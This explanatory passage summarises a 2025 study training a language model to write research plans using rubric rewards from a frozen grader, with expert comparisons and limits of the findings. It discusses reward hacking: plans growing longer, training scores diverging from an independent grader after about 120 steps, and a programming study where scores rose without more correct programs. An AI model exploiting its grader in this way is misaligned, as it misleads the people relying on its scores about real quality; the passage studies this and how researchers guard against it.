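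### A gain that human experts confirmed

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the original model to grade each plan against a rubric. For 100 research goals, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models, with three experts for each goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of the comparisons, give or take 5.3 points. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for two.

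The researchers had taken two precautions against reward hacking. They penalised any plan longer than 750 words, because early trials had produced much longer plans. They also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade plans throughout training. After about 120 steps, the training grader's scores kept rising but Claude's scores began to diverge from them, so the researchers used the version from step 100. The experts didn't judge any later version, and might have rated one less favourably.

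Even with stronger graders, agreement on individual plans was modest, with a kappa of 0.297 between the majority verdict of three frontier models and the experts' consensus. In Wen and colleagues' programming study, by contrast, the training score agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but training did not make the programs more correct. Noisy verdicts can still lead to a real improvement if their errors largely cancel out over many examples. If the model finds a consistent way to exploit the score, however, training can do harm even when agreement is high.

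The experts preferred the trained plans for soundness and for meeting the requirements, but only 43.7% of comparisons favoured them for clarity and 36.4% for feasibility. The training grader had rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude had rated them as less efficient. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study does not show that they would lead to better research.
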